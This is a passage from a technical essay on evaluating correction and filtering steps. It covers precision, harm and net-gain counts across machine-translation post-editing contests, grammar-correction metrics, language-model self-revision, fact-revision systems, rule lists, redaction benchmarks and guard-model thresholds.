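The organisers also compare each changed sentence's TER before and after, and count how many sentences improved and how many deteriorated. They have calculated precision from these counts in two ways. Chatterjee, Federmann and colleagues (2019), in *Findings of the WMT 2019 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*, divided by all the changed sentences. Bhattacharyya, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*, left out changed sentences whose TER stayed the same:

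precision (2019) = improved ÷ modified

precision (2023) = improved ÷ (improved + deteriorated)

The table applies both definitions to six entries. The 2019 test sets had 1,023 sentences each, and the 2023 set had 1,000.

| Entry | Modified | Improved | Deteriorated | Precision (2019) | Precision (2023) | Change in TER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 German, Unbabel | 366 | 187 | 110 | 51% | 63% | −0.78 |
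| 2019 German, POSTECH | 207 | 127 | 41 | 61% | 76% | −0.73 |
| 2019 Russian, best entry | 92 | 17 | 49 | 18% | 26% | +0.43 |
| 2023 Marathi, Korea University | 374 | 153 | 165 | 41% | 48% | +1.13 |
| 2023 Marathi, KAIST | 989 | 193 | 777 | 20% | 20% | +31.95 |
| 2023 Marathi, Huawei and Xiamen (late) | 244 | 110 | 102 | 45% | 52% | −0.86 |

The newer definition is convenient because a figure above 50% means that more sentences got better than got worse. In 2023 only the late entry passed 50%, and it was also the only one to beat the baseline. However, the newer definition treats a sentence whose TER is unchanged as if it had not been edited. The TER also stays the same when a system replaces one wrong word with another, or fixes one error and introduces another.

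Comparing precision scores that use different definitions can mislead readers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues contrast the 2023 entries' average precision of 29.6% with the 2020 winner's 69%. The 69% uses the older definition, since the winner improved 625 of the 905 sentences it modified. It worsened 177, so its precision under the newer definition would be 78%. The comparison is also between an average and a winner. The best official entry of 2023 had a precision of 48%, so the like-for-like drop is from 78% to 48%.

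Precision alone didn't determine the results of the 2019 German contest. POSTECH was ten points more precise than Unbabel by the older definition, but Unbabel changed many more sentences, and their TER scores did not differ significantly. Human raters scored how well each translation conveyed the source on a scale of 0 to 100. They gave the raw translation 87.4, POSTECH 88.1, Unbabel 88.9 and the human corrections 90.4, so Unbabel closed about half the gap between the raw translation and the human corrections.

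Sentence counts also don't measure how bad a change is. One of the 2019 Russian entries modified only 26 sentences, improving 5 and worsening 18, yet it had the worst TER of the four entries, 19.48 against a baseline of 16.16. Unless the published count is wrong, those few changes must have been very bad.

### When the original is already good

Post-editing systems had an easier task when machine translation was poor. The table gives Bhattacharyya and colleagues' figures for how much the best official entry changed the TER in several contests.

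| Contest | Translation engine | TER before editing | Best entry's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 German, IT | phrase-based | 24.48 | −4.88 |
| 2018 German, IT | phrase-based | 24.24 | −6.24 |
| 2018 German, IT | neural | 16.84 | −0.38 |
| 2019 Russian, IT | neural | 16.16 | +0.43 |
| 2020 German, Wikipedia | neural | 31.56 | −11.35 |
| 2021 German, Wikipedia | neural | 18.05 | −0.77 |
| 2022 Marathi, mixed | neural | 20.28 | −3.49 |
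| 2023 Marathi, mixed | neural | 26.60 | +1.13 |

The two 2018 contests make the best comparison because they used the same language and subject and differed only in the translation engine. The best gain was 6.24 points on output from the older phrase-based engine, but only 0.38 on output from the neural one.

Better translations are harder to correct automatically because the training data contain fewer errors to learn from, the test set contains fewer errors to fix, and more correct sentences can be spoiled. In the 2019 Russian set, 61.4% of the translations needed no change, so any edit to them would count as harm. The 2020 contest, by contrast, used a general-purpose translation engine on Wikipedia text. Only about 7% of the German translations were perfect or nearly so, and the gains were the largest in the contest's history.

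Across the contests up to 2022, the correlation between the initial TER and the size of the gain was above 0.83. The 2023 contest didn't fit this pattern. Its average TER suggested plenty of room for improvement, but about 45% of the translations were perfect or nearly so, and another 20% were so poor that an editor would have had to start again. Only the rest offered much that a corrector could safely fix. An evaluator who reports the average quality of the originals should therefore also report the spread.

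In *Can Automatic Post-Editing Improve NMT?*, Chollampatt, Tan and colleagues (2020) offered a more hopeful explanation, that the systems had too few human corrections to learn from. They collected 161,000 corrected subtitles, roughly ten times as many as the WMT contests usually supplied, and trained a system that cut the TER from 28.06 to 23.72. When they trained it on about as many examples as WMT had offered in 2018, its output was no better than the unedited text on one of three measures and only slightly better on the other two.

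Even with more training data, the system still made good translations worse. When Chollampatt and colleagues grouped sentences by the quality of the original translation, the system helped most with the worst group and did harm in the best, where the TER was 10 or less. The improvements also didn't carry over to other subjects. The same kind of system, trained only on subtitles, raised the TER on the IT texts from WMT from 16.84 to 39.30.

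Their human evaluation shows why a score for changed outputs should be reported with the coverage. Five translators rated the original, the automatic correction and a human correction on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which was which. The averages were 3.4, 3.9 and 4.3. But the translators saw only sentences that the system had altered in more than punctuation or formatting, and it had altered only 2,815 of 10,000 in this way. If the quality of the other sentences didn't change, the average gain over all the subtitles was 0.14 points, not 0.5.

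### How cautious an editor should be

*LangMark* asks how conservative a model should be when deciding whether a text needs an edit. The dataset contains about 207,000 marketing segments, translated from English into seven languages by an engine specialised in one company's documents and then corrected by linguists. Its precision and recall score only the decision to edit:

precision = segments that both the model and the linguist changed ÷ segments the model changed

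recall = segments that both the model and the linguist changed ÷ segments the linguist changed

A model that rewrote every segment into nonsense would have a recall of 100% by this definition, but the measures still help distinguish models that make few changes from those that make many. GPT-4o had high precision and low recall, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed more of the segments that needed work and also more of those that didn't. GPT-4o did better on chrF, which measures the overlap of short character sequences with the reference. In Japanese, where the originals were weak, GPT-4o raised the score from 70.2 to 73.9, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered it to 67.1. In Portuguese, where the originals already scored 89.4, GPT-4o lowered the score by 0.2 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 3.0. Both models are from 2024, so the scores themselves are out of date.

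Cautious models may score well partly because of how edits are scored. *LangMark* points out that a model that makes a few accurate edits can outscore one that finds more of the errors but doesn't fix them exactly as a human would. The paper calls for a measure that combines the quality of the final text with the number of edits, but doesn't propose one.

Developers have also tried to help systems decide when to edit. The late entry in the 2023 contest used a *quality estimator*, a model that predicts how good a translation is without seeing a reference, to choose between the original and edited versions of each sentence. It changed the fewest sentences of any entry. In the 2025 WMT task on error correction, every system received the source, the translation and a quality annotation, including a sentence score and marks on suspected errors. Lavie (2025) reports in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared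 Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that minimal editing remained challenging even with this information. The WMT (2026) programme includes a separate task on detecting error-free segments, which tests the decision to leave a text alone without also testing the repair.

### Grammar correction, one edit at a time

Researchers in grammar correction usually score individual edits instead of whole sentences. Here is a made-up example:

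- Original: At Monday she discussed about the plan with two friend.
- Reference: On Monday she discussed the plan with two friends.
- System: On Monday she talked about the plan with two friend.

The reference has three edits, which replace "At" with "On", delete "about" and make "friend" plural. The system makes two, replacing "At" with "On" and "discussed" with "talked". One of the system's two edits matches the reference, so precision is 1/2. That match covers one of the three reference edits, so recall is 1/3. The F-beta score defined earlier is 0.40 at β = 1 and 0.45 at β = 0.5.

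Matching a system's edits to the reference is harder when the two group words differently. An annotator may record an edit as replacing "discussed about" with "discussed", while a simple comparison of the texts shows only that "about" was deleted. In *Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2012), Dahlmeier and Ng introduced a scorer called *MaxMatch*, which divides a system's changes into edits in the way that best matches the reference.

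ERRANT, which Bryant, Felice and Briscoe introduced in *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (2017), uses the same rules to divide the system's output and the reference into edits, so neither text influences how the other is divided. It also labels each edit by type, so changing "At" to "On" counts as a preposition replacement. An evaluator can then report precision on prepositions separately from precision on verbs, which can reveal a type of edit that is usually wrong even when overall precision is good.

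The CoNLL-2014 contest, in which systems corrected student essays, used MaxMatch with β = 0.5, whereas the previous year's contest had used β = 1. The organisers reasoned that people will accept a grammar checker only if its suggestions are accurate, and that a wrong correction is worse than a missed error. Cambridge's system had a precision of 39.7% and a recall of 30.1%, and the runner-up, from Illinois and Columbia, had 41.8% and 24.9%. Cambridge won by only half a point, 37.3 to 36.8, but would have won by about three points at β = 1.

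Whatever the value of β, the F-score is zero for a system that makes ten edits, all wrong, and by convention it is also zero for a system that leaves the essay unchanged. A score of 37 also doesn't show whether the essays were better or worse after the edits.

Felice and Briscoe proposed the *I-measure* to fix this in *Towards a Standard Evaluation Method for Grammatical Error Detection and Correction* (2015). It compares the original, the system's text and the reference word by word and calculates a weighted accuracy:

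A = (2 × right changes + words rightly left alone) ÷ (2 × (right changes + wrong changes) + words rightly left alone + missed errors)

The 2 is a weight that the evaluator can alter. It makes a right change worth more than a word rightly left alone, and a wrong change worse than a missed error. (A further term, which the example doesn't need, covers errors that the system replaces with different errors.) The I-measure then compares A for the system with A for the untouched original:

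I = (A_system − A_original) ÷ (1 − A_original), if the system's accuracy is higher

I = A_system ÷ A_original − 1, if it is lower

The I-measure runs from −1 to 1, and leaving the text alone scores 0. In the original sentence, 7 of the 10 words are right, so A_original is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.70. The system makes one right change and one wrong change, misses two errors and correctly leaves six words alone, so A_system is (2 + 6) ÷ (4 + 6 + 2), or 0.67. I is therefore 0.67 ÷ 0.70 − 1, or about −0.05, which means that the system made the sentence slightly worse by this measure.

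### Valid edits that the references lack

A human reader would disagree with that result, because "talked about the plan" is good English and fixes the same error as "discussed the plan". The scorer counts it as wrong because the annotator chose the other repair, and also counts "about" as a missed error. If a second reference read "On Monday she talked about the plan with two friends", the system's precision against it would be 100%, its F-score at β = 0.5 would rise from 0.45 to 0.91, and its I-measure would rise from −0.05 to +0.72.

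In real data, too, a correction can improve a sentence but worsen its score. Chatterjee (2019), in *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation*, illustrates over-correction with the sentence "All values, even primitive values, are objects". The machine translation was "alle Werte, auch Grundwerte, handelt es sich um Objekte", and the post-editing system changed it to "Alle Werte, auch Grundwerte, sind Objekte". The human reference was "Bei allen Werten, auch Grundwerten, handelt es sich um Objekte". Counting words only, the machine translation is four edits from the reference and the system's version is eight, which doubles the TER, so Chatterjee describes the system as having introduced more errors. But the system's version is correct German, while the machine translation is ungrammatical because "handelt es sich um" needs the "Bei" in the reference.

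KAIST's entry in the 2023 contest suggests that this can distort a whole evaluation. The team prompted GPT-3.5, which rewrote nearly every sentence, and by TER it made 777 of 1,000 translations worse. Translators who rated the meaning gave its output an average of 64.8 out of 100, against 65.9 for the untouched text. Standardised scores, which adjust for how strict each translator was, put it slightly ahead. For this entry, the human ratings are hard to reconcile with the automatic results, although Bhattacharyya and colleagues say the ratings confirmed those results. Most of the 777 changes can't have damaged the meaning much, but they can't have improved it much either, since human corrections of the same sentences scored 83.8.

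References can exaggerate the harm done by edits, but that doesn't show that most unmatched edits are valid. Chatterjee and colleagues tested this on the 2019 German entries by adding a second reference, an independent human translation. If the systems had been making valid changes that the first reference lacked, the second should have improved their scores more than the unedited text's. On average it helped them less, lowering their TER by 0.46 points and the unedited text's by 0.57. This is modest evidence, because one extra translation covers only a tiny part of what a good translator might write.

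Another reply is to keep the references and change what counts as a good score. Bryant and Ng's annotators averaged 73% when scored against one another, so a grammar corrector that reaches 73% does about as well as a person, and 100% is not a sensible target. This makes the score easier to interpret but doesn't change developers' incentives. Choshen and Abend argue in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2018) that tuning systems to such scores makes them correct too little, because a valid edit has a good chance of counting as an error.

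The I-measure suffers from this more than the F-score does. On the CoNLL-2014 entries, it gave first place to a system that found less than 2% of the errors, because that system also made few unmatched edits. In *Ground Truth for Grammatical Error Correction Metrics* (2015), Napoles and colleagues had people rank the entries. The I-measure's ranking had almost no correlation with theirs, while MaxMatch's had a moderate one. In a similar study that year, Grundkiewicz and colleagues found that people ranked most of the systems above the uncorrected essays. Comparing with the original is still the right idea, but it needs either several references or people who judge whether each edit is acceptable.

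### Models that revise their own answers

Mathematics problems avoid most of this trouble because a solution either matches the answer key or doesn't. Researchers often use them to test whether a language model can improve its own work.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their answers and try again, without telling them whether they had been right. After two rounds on grade-school problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. It kept 74.7% of its answers, changed 7.6% from wrong to right and 8.8% from right to wrong, and replaced 8.9% with a different wrong answer. Zhang's four-cell tables omit that last figure, which is needed to calculate precision properly. Here, the share of changes that corrected an answer was 7.6 ÷ 25.3, or 30%. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, which fits the pattern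 in translation, where an editor has more to spoil when the original is good.

Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced some of them to experimenters' unfair use of the answer key to stop the model from revising once it was right. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Since the model revised only wrong answers, it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Nobody has the answer key in a real product, so an evaluator should check what information was used to choose which outputs to revise.

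They also compared revision with another use of the same computing power. When several copies of a model debated a problem, producing six responses in all, accuracy was 83.2%. Taking the most common of six independent answers gave 85.3%. A correction step can therefore do better than leaving the output uncorrected and still be a poor use of computing power.

A year later, Google DeepMind researchers trained models specifically to revise. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, *SCoRe*, which rewards a model for improving between its first and second attempts. The paper reports both directions of change as shares of all the problems in a harder mathematics test:

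| Gemini 1.5 Flash | First attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Second attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 64.4% |

The effect of revision went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. The model had mainly learned when to leave its answer alone, since 14.4 of the 15.6 points of improvement came from breaking fewer right answers and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. The share of initially right answers that revision broke fell from 30% to about 2%.

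In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same errors either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output. The 14 models tested often corrected an error in the user's message but missed it in their own output, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. This is a large gain in recall, but because the tests were built around inserted errors, they provide little evidence of how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

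Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before replying, now do much of their revising before the user sees anything. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that after such models first reached a candidate answer in mathematics, further reflection mostly confirmed it and rarely changed it. Cutting the reflection short reduced the text the models generated by about a quarter and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. An evaluator can treat the first candidate answer as the original and count changes from there, which separates the benefit of revising from the benefit of thinking at length before answering.

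Zhang's 2026 results, described earlier, show that revision can still improve or worsen answers, so the claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is too broad for current models. Their method of counting still applies. A developer who adds a revision step needs to know how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong, for the model and kind of task they are using.

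### Correcting factual claims

A system that corrects factual claims can improve its score by deleting whatever it can't verify. *RARR: Researching and Revising What Language Models Say, Using Language Models* (Gao, Dai et al., 2022) presents an evaluation designed to catch this. The RARR system writes questions about a passage, searches the web for answers and edits the passage where the evidence conflicts with it.

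They score two things separately. *Attribution* is the share of sentences that human raters find fully supported by the evidence. *Preservation* combines a human judgement of whether the edited passage keeps the original's intent with a measure of how much of the text survives:

text preserved = 1 − (characters edited ÷ characters in the original), or 0 if that is negative

A rewrite scores 0 for preservation if it loses the passage's original intent. Otherwise, it scores the share of the original text that it preserves. Correcting two digits of a date in a 60-character sentence gives 97%, so a small, accurate repair lowers preservation only slightly. The overall score is the harmonic mean of attribution and preservation.

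The table gives results for passages that Google's PaLM model wrote in answer to factual questions. EFEC is an earlier correction system. The first row follows from the paper's formula but does not appear in the paper.

| | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the text alone | 35.4% | 35.4% | 100% | 52.3 |
| EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% | 17.1 |
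| RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% | 57.0 |

EFEC has the highest attribution score, five points ahead of RARR, but its preservation score shows that it achieved this by replacing most of what the passages said. RARR scores 57.0 overall, far above EFEC's 17.1 but less than five points above the score for leaving the passages unchanged. The comparison with unchanged passages is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to install RARR.

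Attribution measures only whether the evidence that the system found supports a sentence, so a sentence that matches an outdated web page can count as attributed and still be false, as with the bank's interest rate in Microsoft's example. The rise from 35.4% to 43.4% is also a net figure. RARR might have made 8% of sentences match the evidence and harmed none, or fixed 15% and harmed 7%. To find out, an evaluator has to compare each sentence before and after the edit and count the supported claims that lost their support.

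## Scoring rule-based corrections one rule at a time

Many correction steps are lists of written rules, and a single score for the whole list averages good rules with bad ones. Suppose the 400 changes in the earlier example came from four rules, one of which repairs JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data:

| Rule | Fired | Helpful | Neutral | Harmful | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
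| Repair malformed JSON | 170 | 160 | 6 | 4 | 94% |
| Mask phone numbers | 110 | 95 | 5 | 10 | 86% |
| Replace words on a block list | 110 | 17 | 29 | 64 | 15% |
| Mask passwords | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| All rules | 400 | 280 | 40 | 80 | 70% |

The block list causes 64 of the 80 harmful changes, though the overall precision of 70% looks tolerable. Without the block list, the other three rules would have a precision of 91%, and the net gain would rise from 200 to 247.

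Each rule's record should also include examples of its helpful, neutral and harmful changes, chosen at random so that nobody picks the ones that make the rule look good. The counts don show whether the 64 harmful changes have one cause or 64. It also helps to note which output prompted the rule, since that output is no evidence that the rule works elsewhere.

### Errors removed minus errors introduced

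A part-of-speech tagger labels each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. Brill (1995), in *Transformation-Based Error-Driven Learning and Natural Language Processing*, describes a program that learns rules for correcting a simpler tagger's labels. It needs a text that people have already labelled correctly, and it works in a loop:

1. The simple tagger labels the text, for instance by giving each word its most common label.
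2. The program generates candidate rules from templates such as "change label X to label Y if the previous word has label Z".
3. For each candidate, it counts the wrong labels that the rule would correct and subtracts the right labels that it would spoil.
4. It adds the candidate with the highest score to the end of its list and applies that rule to the whole text.
5. It returns to step 2 with the changed text, and stops when no candidate improves the text by more than a set threshold.

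In Brill's illustration, the text starts with 5,100 errors and the program tests four candidate rules. T1 makes no difference, T2 cuts the errors to 3,145, T3 cuts them to 3,910, and T4 raises them to 6,300. The program picks T2 and scores the candidates again. T3 now cuts the errors to 1,231. It removes 1,914 errors after T2 but would have removed only 1,190 by itself, so its first score understated its value in the finished list.

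On newspaper text, the program learned 447 rules and correctly labelled 97.2% of the words in a separate test. The first 200 rules reached 97.0%, so the other 247 corrected a net of about 300 of the 150,000 test words, or slightly more than one word per rule.

NLTK, a Python library for language processing, includes a version of this program that prints a record for every rule. One rule in its documentation relabels a word from noun to preposition if the previous word is a plural noun. The rule fixed 63 labels, broke 16 and changed 162 wrong labels to other wrong labels. Its score is 63 − 16, or 47, the fifth highest of ten. Its precision is 26% if the 162 neutral changes are counted and 80% if they aren't.

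NLTK can also reject rules below a minimum accuracy. In this example, which starts from a very crude tagger, setting the minimum at 99% made the program drop this rule and learn others instead. Accuracy on new text went from 43.8% to 44.0%, a difference of about four words, so excluding the less accurate rules did not reduce accuracy. However, the calculation of a rule's accuracy ignores neutral changes. One rule that passed had fixed 19 labels and broken none, but had also changed 6 wrong labels to other wrong ones.

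### Overlaps and conflicts

Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, present a system in which people write rules to label training data. Each rule votes for a label or abstains, much as a correction rule either fires or leaves the text alone. Snorkel's documentation gives a small example with three rules and five items, shown here with "yes" and "no" as the labels:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
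|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | abstains | no | no |
| Item 2 | abstains | abstains | abstains |
| Item 3 | yes | no | abstains |
| Item 4 | abstains | no | abstains |
| Item 5 | no | no | no |
| Coverage | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Overlaps | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Conflicts | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Coverage is the share of items on which the rule votes. Overlaps are the share on which it and at least one other rule both vote, and conflicts are the share on which it and at least one other rule vote differently. All three divide by the total number of items and need no human labels.

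Measuring a rule's accuracy does require labels. Snorkel compares each rule's votes with a small set of human labels and calls the result "empirical accuracy". astarostap, a user of the related tool Metal, found by experiment that the figure under this name was each rule's precision, and a maintainer agreed that "accuracy" was usually a misnomer. Snorkel can also estimate accuracies without labels, from how often the rules agree. Because two rules that share a mistake will agree too, Ratner and colleagues also model correlations between rules and keep a labelled test set that nobody looks at during development.

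A rule with perfect precision can still add little. Rubrix's *Weak supervision*, a tutorial for another labelling tool, has a spam rule that looks for the phrase "check out". The rule was right on all 45 human-labelled comments that it matched. It covered 24.3% of all comments, but at least one other rule also covered about 97% of those (23.6% of all comments). One of the other rules seems to be a second version of the same rule. Deleting the rule might hardly change the final labels.

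### When two rules make the same changes

Overlap can turn a useful rule into a harmful one. Alone, rule B makes 200 changes, 120 good and 80 bad. Rule A, which runs first, already makes 100 of those good changes and 20 of the bad ones. B now adds only 20 good changes and 60 bad ones, so its precision falls from 60% to 25%. If A makes no other changes, the four possible set-ups are:

| Rules running | Helpful | Harmful | Net gain |
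|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 100 | 20 | +80 |
| B only | 120 | 80 | +40 |
| A, then B | 120 | 80 | +40 |

In a *leave-one-out test*, the evaluator removes one rule, runs the rest on the same outputs and compares the results. Removing B raises the net gain from 40 to 80, so B does more harm than good. Removing A changes nothing, because B then makes all of A's changes. A developer who deleted both rules as useless would lose the net gain of 80 that A produces alone. It is safer to remove one rule and then repeat the tests. If B is removed first, the repeated test shows that removing A would lower the net gain from 80 to 0.

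If B ran first, its log would contain 120 good changes and 80 bad ones, and A's would be empty, although users would receive the same text. A log of which rule made each change therefore depends on the order of the rules, unlike the leave-one-out results here.

The order of the rules can also change the text itself. Suppose one rule masks ten-digit numbers as phone numbers, and another masks booking codes made of "BK" and ten digits. If the phone rule runs first, it leaves "BK" in front of a placeholder, and the booking rule no longer finds a match. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, avoid this by having every rule read the original text. Their program collects the matches, takes the one that starts earliest (or the longest, if several start together) and skips any that overlap it.

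Even a single rule can interact with itself. Brill gives the sequence AAAAAA and the rule "change A to B if the preceding label is A". If the program finds all the matches before changing anything, the result is ABBBBB. If it works from left to right and makes each change at once, the result is ABABAB.

In part-of-speech tagging, interactions between rules were limited. Ramshaw and Marcus, in *Exploring the Statistical Derivation of Transformational Rule Sequences for Part-of-Speech Tagging*, found that changes depended on earlier ones at 396 of 3,395 changed places, or about 12%. When they chose randomly among all the rules with a positive score, instead of taking the best each time, the program needed more rules but reached nearly the same accuracy.

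They still saw no obvious way to delete selected rules from a finished list, because rules can have hidden dependencies. In NLTK's example, the noun-to-preposition rule also relabels 50 full stops and commas that follow plural nouns. Two later rules correct those marks, but they apply only where the preposition label is present. Deleting the first rule would therefore disable the other two, and by the printed counts the training text would lose more than 90 correct labels, about twice the rule's own score. But when the program learned a new list without the rule, it produced replacement rules that corrected the same 50 marks directly. A leave-one-out test can therefore overstate a rule's value if nobody repairs the rules that depended on it.

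### Keep, narrow or retire

A rule is worth keeping if a leave-one-out test on fresh outputs shows that it does more good than harm. When a harmful change does more damage than a helpful one does good, the rule needs a higher precision to be worth keeping, called its break-even precision.

Narrowing a rule works when the harmful changes share a visible feature that the helpful ones mostly lack. For example, Yashwant and colleagues' rule for dates of birth applies only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so it leaves employment dates alone. Suppose 50 of the 60 harmful changes B adds after A and 2 of its 20 helpful ones are inside quotations. Exempting quotations leaves 18 helpful changes and 10 harmful ones, so B is probably worth keeping. The narrowed rule still needs a test on new outputs, because whoever wrote the exemption had already seen these ones.

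A developer can also leave the rule unchanged and add a later rule to undo some of its changes. Brill's program did this with unknown words. Its first rule labels words ending in "-s" as plural, which is wrong for "actress", and its 18th changes words ending in "-ss" back to singular. This works, but anyone who edits one rule has to remember the other. In Brill's list, a later rule can change the output of any earlier rule. *A Robust Transformation-Based Learning Approach Using Ripple Down Rules for Part-of-Speech Tagging* (2014) instead describes a tree of rules, in which each new rule comes from only a subset of the errors.

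If no condition separates a rule's good changes from its bad ones, it is better to retire the rule. A redundant rule can go too, as long as the rules that duplicate it stay.

### Redaction

A redaction rule can miss an identifier or delete harmless text. The first mistake exposes someone's personal data, and the second makes the text less useful. Yashwant and colleagues counted them separately in a test on 100 invented résumés, which contained 900 identifiers to remove and 600 work-related terms to keep. (They redacted text on its way to a language model, but the same rules could run on a model's answers.)

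One of the four designs used only regular expressions and a rule that removes the name of the résumé's owner. It caught 800 of the 900 identifiers, a recall of 88.9%, and deleted none of the 600 terms, so its precision on the scored items was 100%. It missed all 100 referees' names but caught every identifier of the other eight types, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

The per-rule records could not have shown this, because no rule existed to catch those names. An evaluator therefore needs a second table that lists how many identifiers of each type the whole system missed.

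The other three designs added a model that recognises names, and they caught all 900 identifiers. The fastest took about 13 milliseconds longer per résumé than the regular expressions. The perfect score is weak evidence of how the designs would perform on real documents, since all the résumés had the same layout and there were only five referees.

The name recogniser also took "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person. Yashwant and colleagues fixed this with a stop-list, which discards any detected name that contains a listed word. With "jack" on the list, the system could leave a referee called Jack Miller in the text. Judging whether the fix is worthwhile requires separate counts of the needless deletions it prevents and the identifiers it causes the system to miss.

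Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *RedactionBench*, tested 35 models on 200 more varied documents. They divided the text into items that a system must always redact, items that depend on the context and text that is safe to leave. Their main measure, the R-Score, is roughly

R-Score = mandatory items covered ÷ (all mandatory items + penalties for needless or badly placed redactions)

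OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model built to remove personal data, scored 0.58, while the largest language models scored 0.71 when they could use file-editing tools. OpenAI claims state-of-the-art results for the filter on a different benchmark. It also recommends human review for sensitive uses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text*.

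The R-Score is convenient for ranking, but it combines missed items and needless deletions into one number. Suppose a document has 100 mandatory items. A system that covers 60 of them and deletes nothing else scores 0.60, and so does one that covers all 100 but makes 67 needless deletions. A hospital would probably want the second system, while a company that summarises public reports might prefer the first.

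Precision is hard to measure here because people disagree about which context-dependent items to redact. In one study, 85 participants redacted 89.4% of the mandatory items, 47.7% of the context-dependent ones and 5.9% of the safe text. Some redacted nearly all the context-dependent items and others almost none. Given the number of items of each type in the study, these rates give a precision of roughly 83% if every context-dependent redaction counts as right, 64% if those redactions are excluded, and 30% if they all count as wrong.

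### Word lists and malformed output

A block list of 500 words is 500 rules, and each word needs its own record. Most of the list's harm may come from two or three entries, such as "kill" in answers about how to "kill a process" on a computer. Matching only whole words helps, because a rule that searches for a vulgar word inside longer ones will flag the name of the English town Scunthorpe. The evaluator should compare the whole sentence before and after the change. If an insult is still clear with one word replaced by asterisks, the change was neutral.

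A program can test whether a repair to malformed output produced valid JSON, but valid JSON can still have the wrong content. Suppose a model reaches its length limit after seven of ten items, and a rule adds the missing bracket. The file now loads, and nobody notices that three items are missing. Without the repair, the software would have reported an error and could have requested the output again. The record should therefore give separate counts for repairs that produced valid output and repairs that produced the right content.

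Such rules can also damage output that was fine. A rule that replaces every apostrophe with a double quotation mark will fix some malformed files and break any valid one that contains "don't". The simplest way to narrow the rule is to run it only on output that fails the validity test.

### Rare rules and overfitting

A rule that has fired twice and helped both times has a measured precision of 100%, but a rule that is right only half the time has a one in four chance of the same record. Among 100 rules like that, about 25 would look perfect after two firings each. An interval estimate shows this uncertainty. To get more evidence, the evaluator can search stored outputs for places where the rule would have fired, without applying it. If there are still too few cases, it makes sense to judge the rule together with similar ones, or by how much harm its mistakes would do. Masking a harmless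 string as a password does little damage, so a rare password rule may be worth keeping even with little evidence.

Rules also tend to fit the particular examples they were derived from. Ramshaw and Marcus showed this by giving Brill's program a poor template, based on the labels five words away. The resulting rules kept improving the training text but made new text noticeably worse. A rule always corrects the error it was derived from, but most labels elsewhere are already right, and an arbitrary change is likely to make them wrong. If the pattern recurs in the training text, this damage lowers the rule's score and the program rejects it. A pattern that occurs only once doesn't expose the damage, so Brill's system requires a score of at least 2 by default.

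In *When Errors Become the Rule*, a survey of such programs, Uneson finds that they do not overfit easily. This is less reassuring for handwritten rules. Brill's program scores every candidate rule against the entire training text, whereas a developer who writes a rule after a customer complaint may test it only on that complaint. Even with the full check, a rule can score lower on new text. NLTK's noun-to-preposition rule scored 47 on the training text and 27 on new text, although the total for all ten rules fell only from 506 to 479.

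### After the model changes

Brill points out that a list of learned rules also describes the errors of the system it corrects. A new model makes different errors, so an old list may not suit it. As in the earlier examples, corrections that helped a weaker model can do more harm than good when applied to a better model's output.

Developers usually guard against unwanted changes with *regression tests*, which run a system on stored cases with known right answers. Each rule should have some cases that it must change and some hard negatives that it must leave alone. These tests are useful when someone edits a rule or moves it in the list. They can't detect a change in the model, because the stored cases came from the old model and a written rule always does the same thing to the same text. When the model changes, the evaluator has to collect and label new outputs, then repeat the leave-one-out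 tests. Rules that no longer fire are good candidates for removal, since they can't help on the new outputs and might later fire on text nobody has tested.

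## Testing blocking classifiers on labelled sets

A trained classifier usually gives each text a score, whereas a written rule either matches or doesn't. The filter then blocks every text that scores above a threshold. Most *guard models*, which are language models trained to screen text for another model, can be used the same way. Even if a guard model answers only "safe" or "unsafe", it assigns a probability to each word, and an evaluator can use the probability of "unsafe" as the score. Changing the threshold makes the classifier stricter or more lenient, so its error rates apply only to the threshold at which they were measured.

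To test a classifier, the evaluator labels a set of prompts or responses, scores them with the classifier and counts the errors at one or more thresholds. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. F1 is the F-beta score at β = 1, and the last column shows what precision would be if only one prompt in 1,000 were harmful.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision on the test set | F1 | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
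|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% | 8% | 92.2% | 0.94 | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 85% | 1% | 98.8% | 0.91 | 7.8% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.75 | 37.5% |

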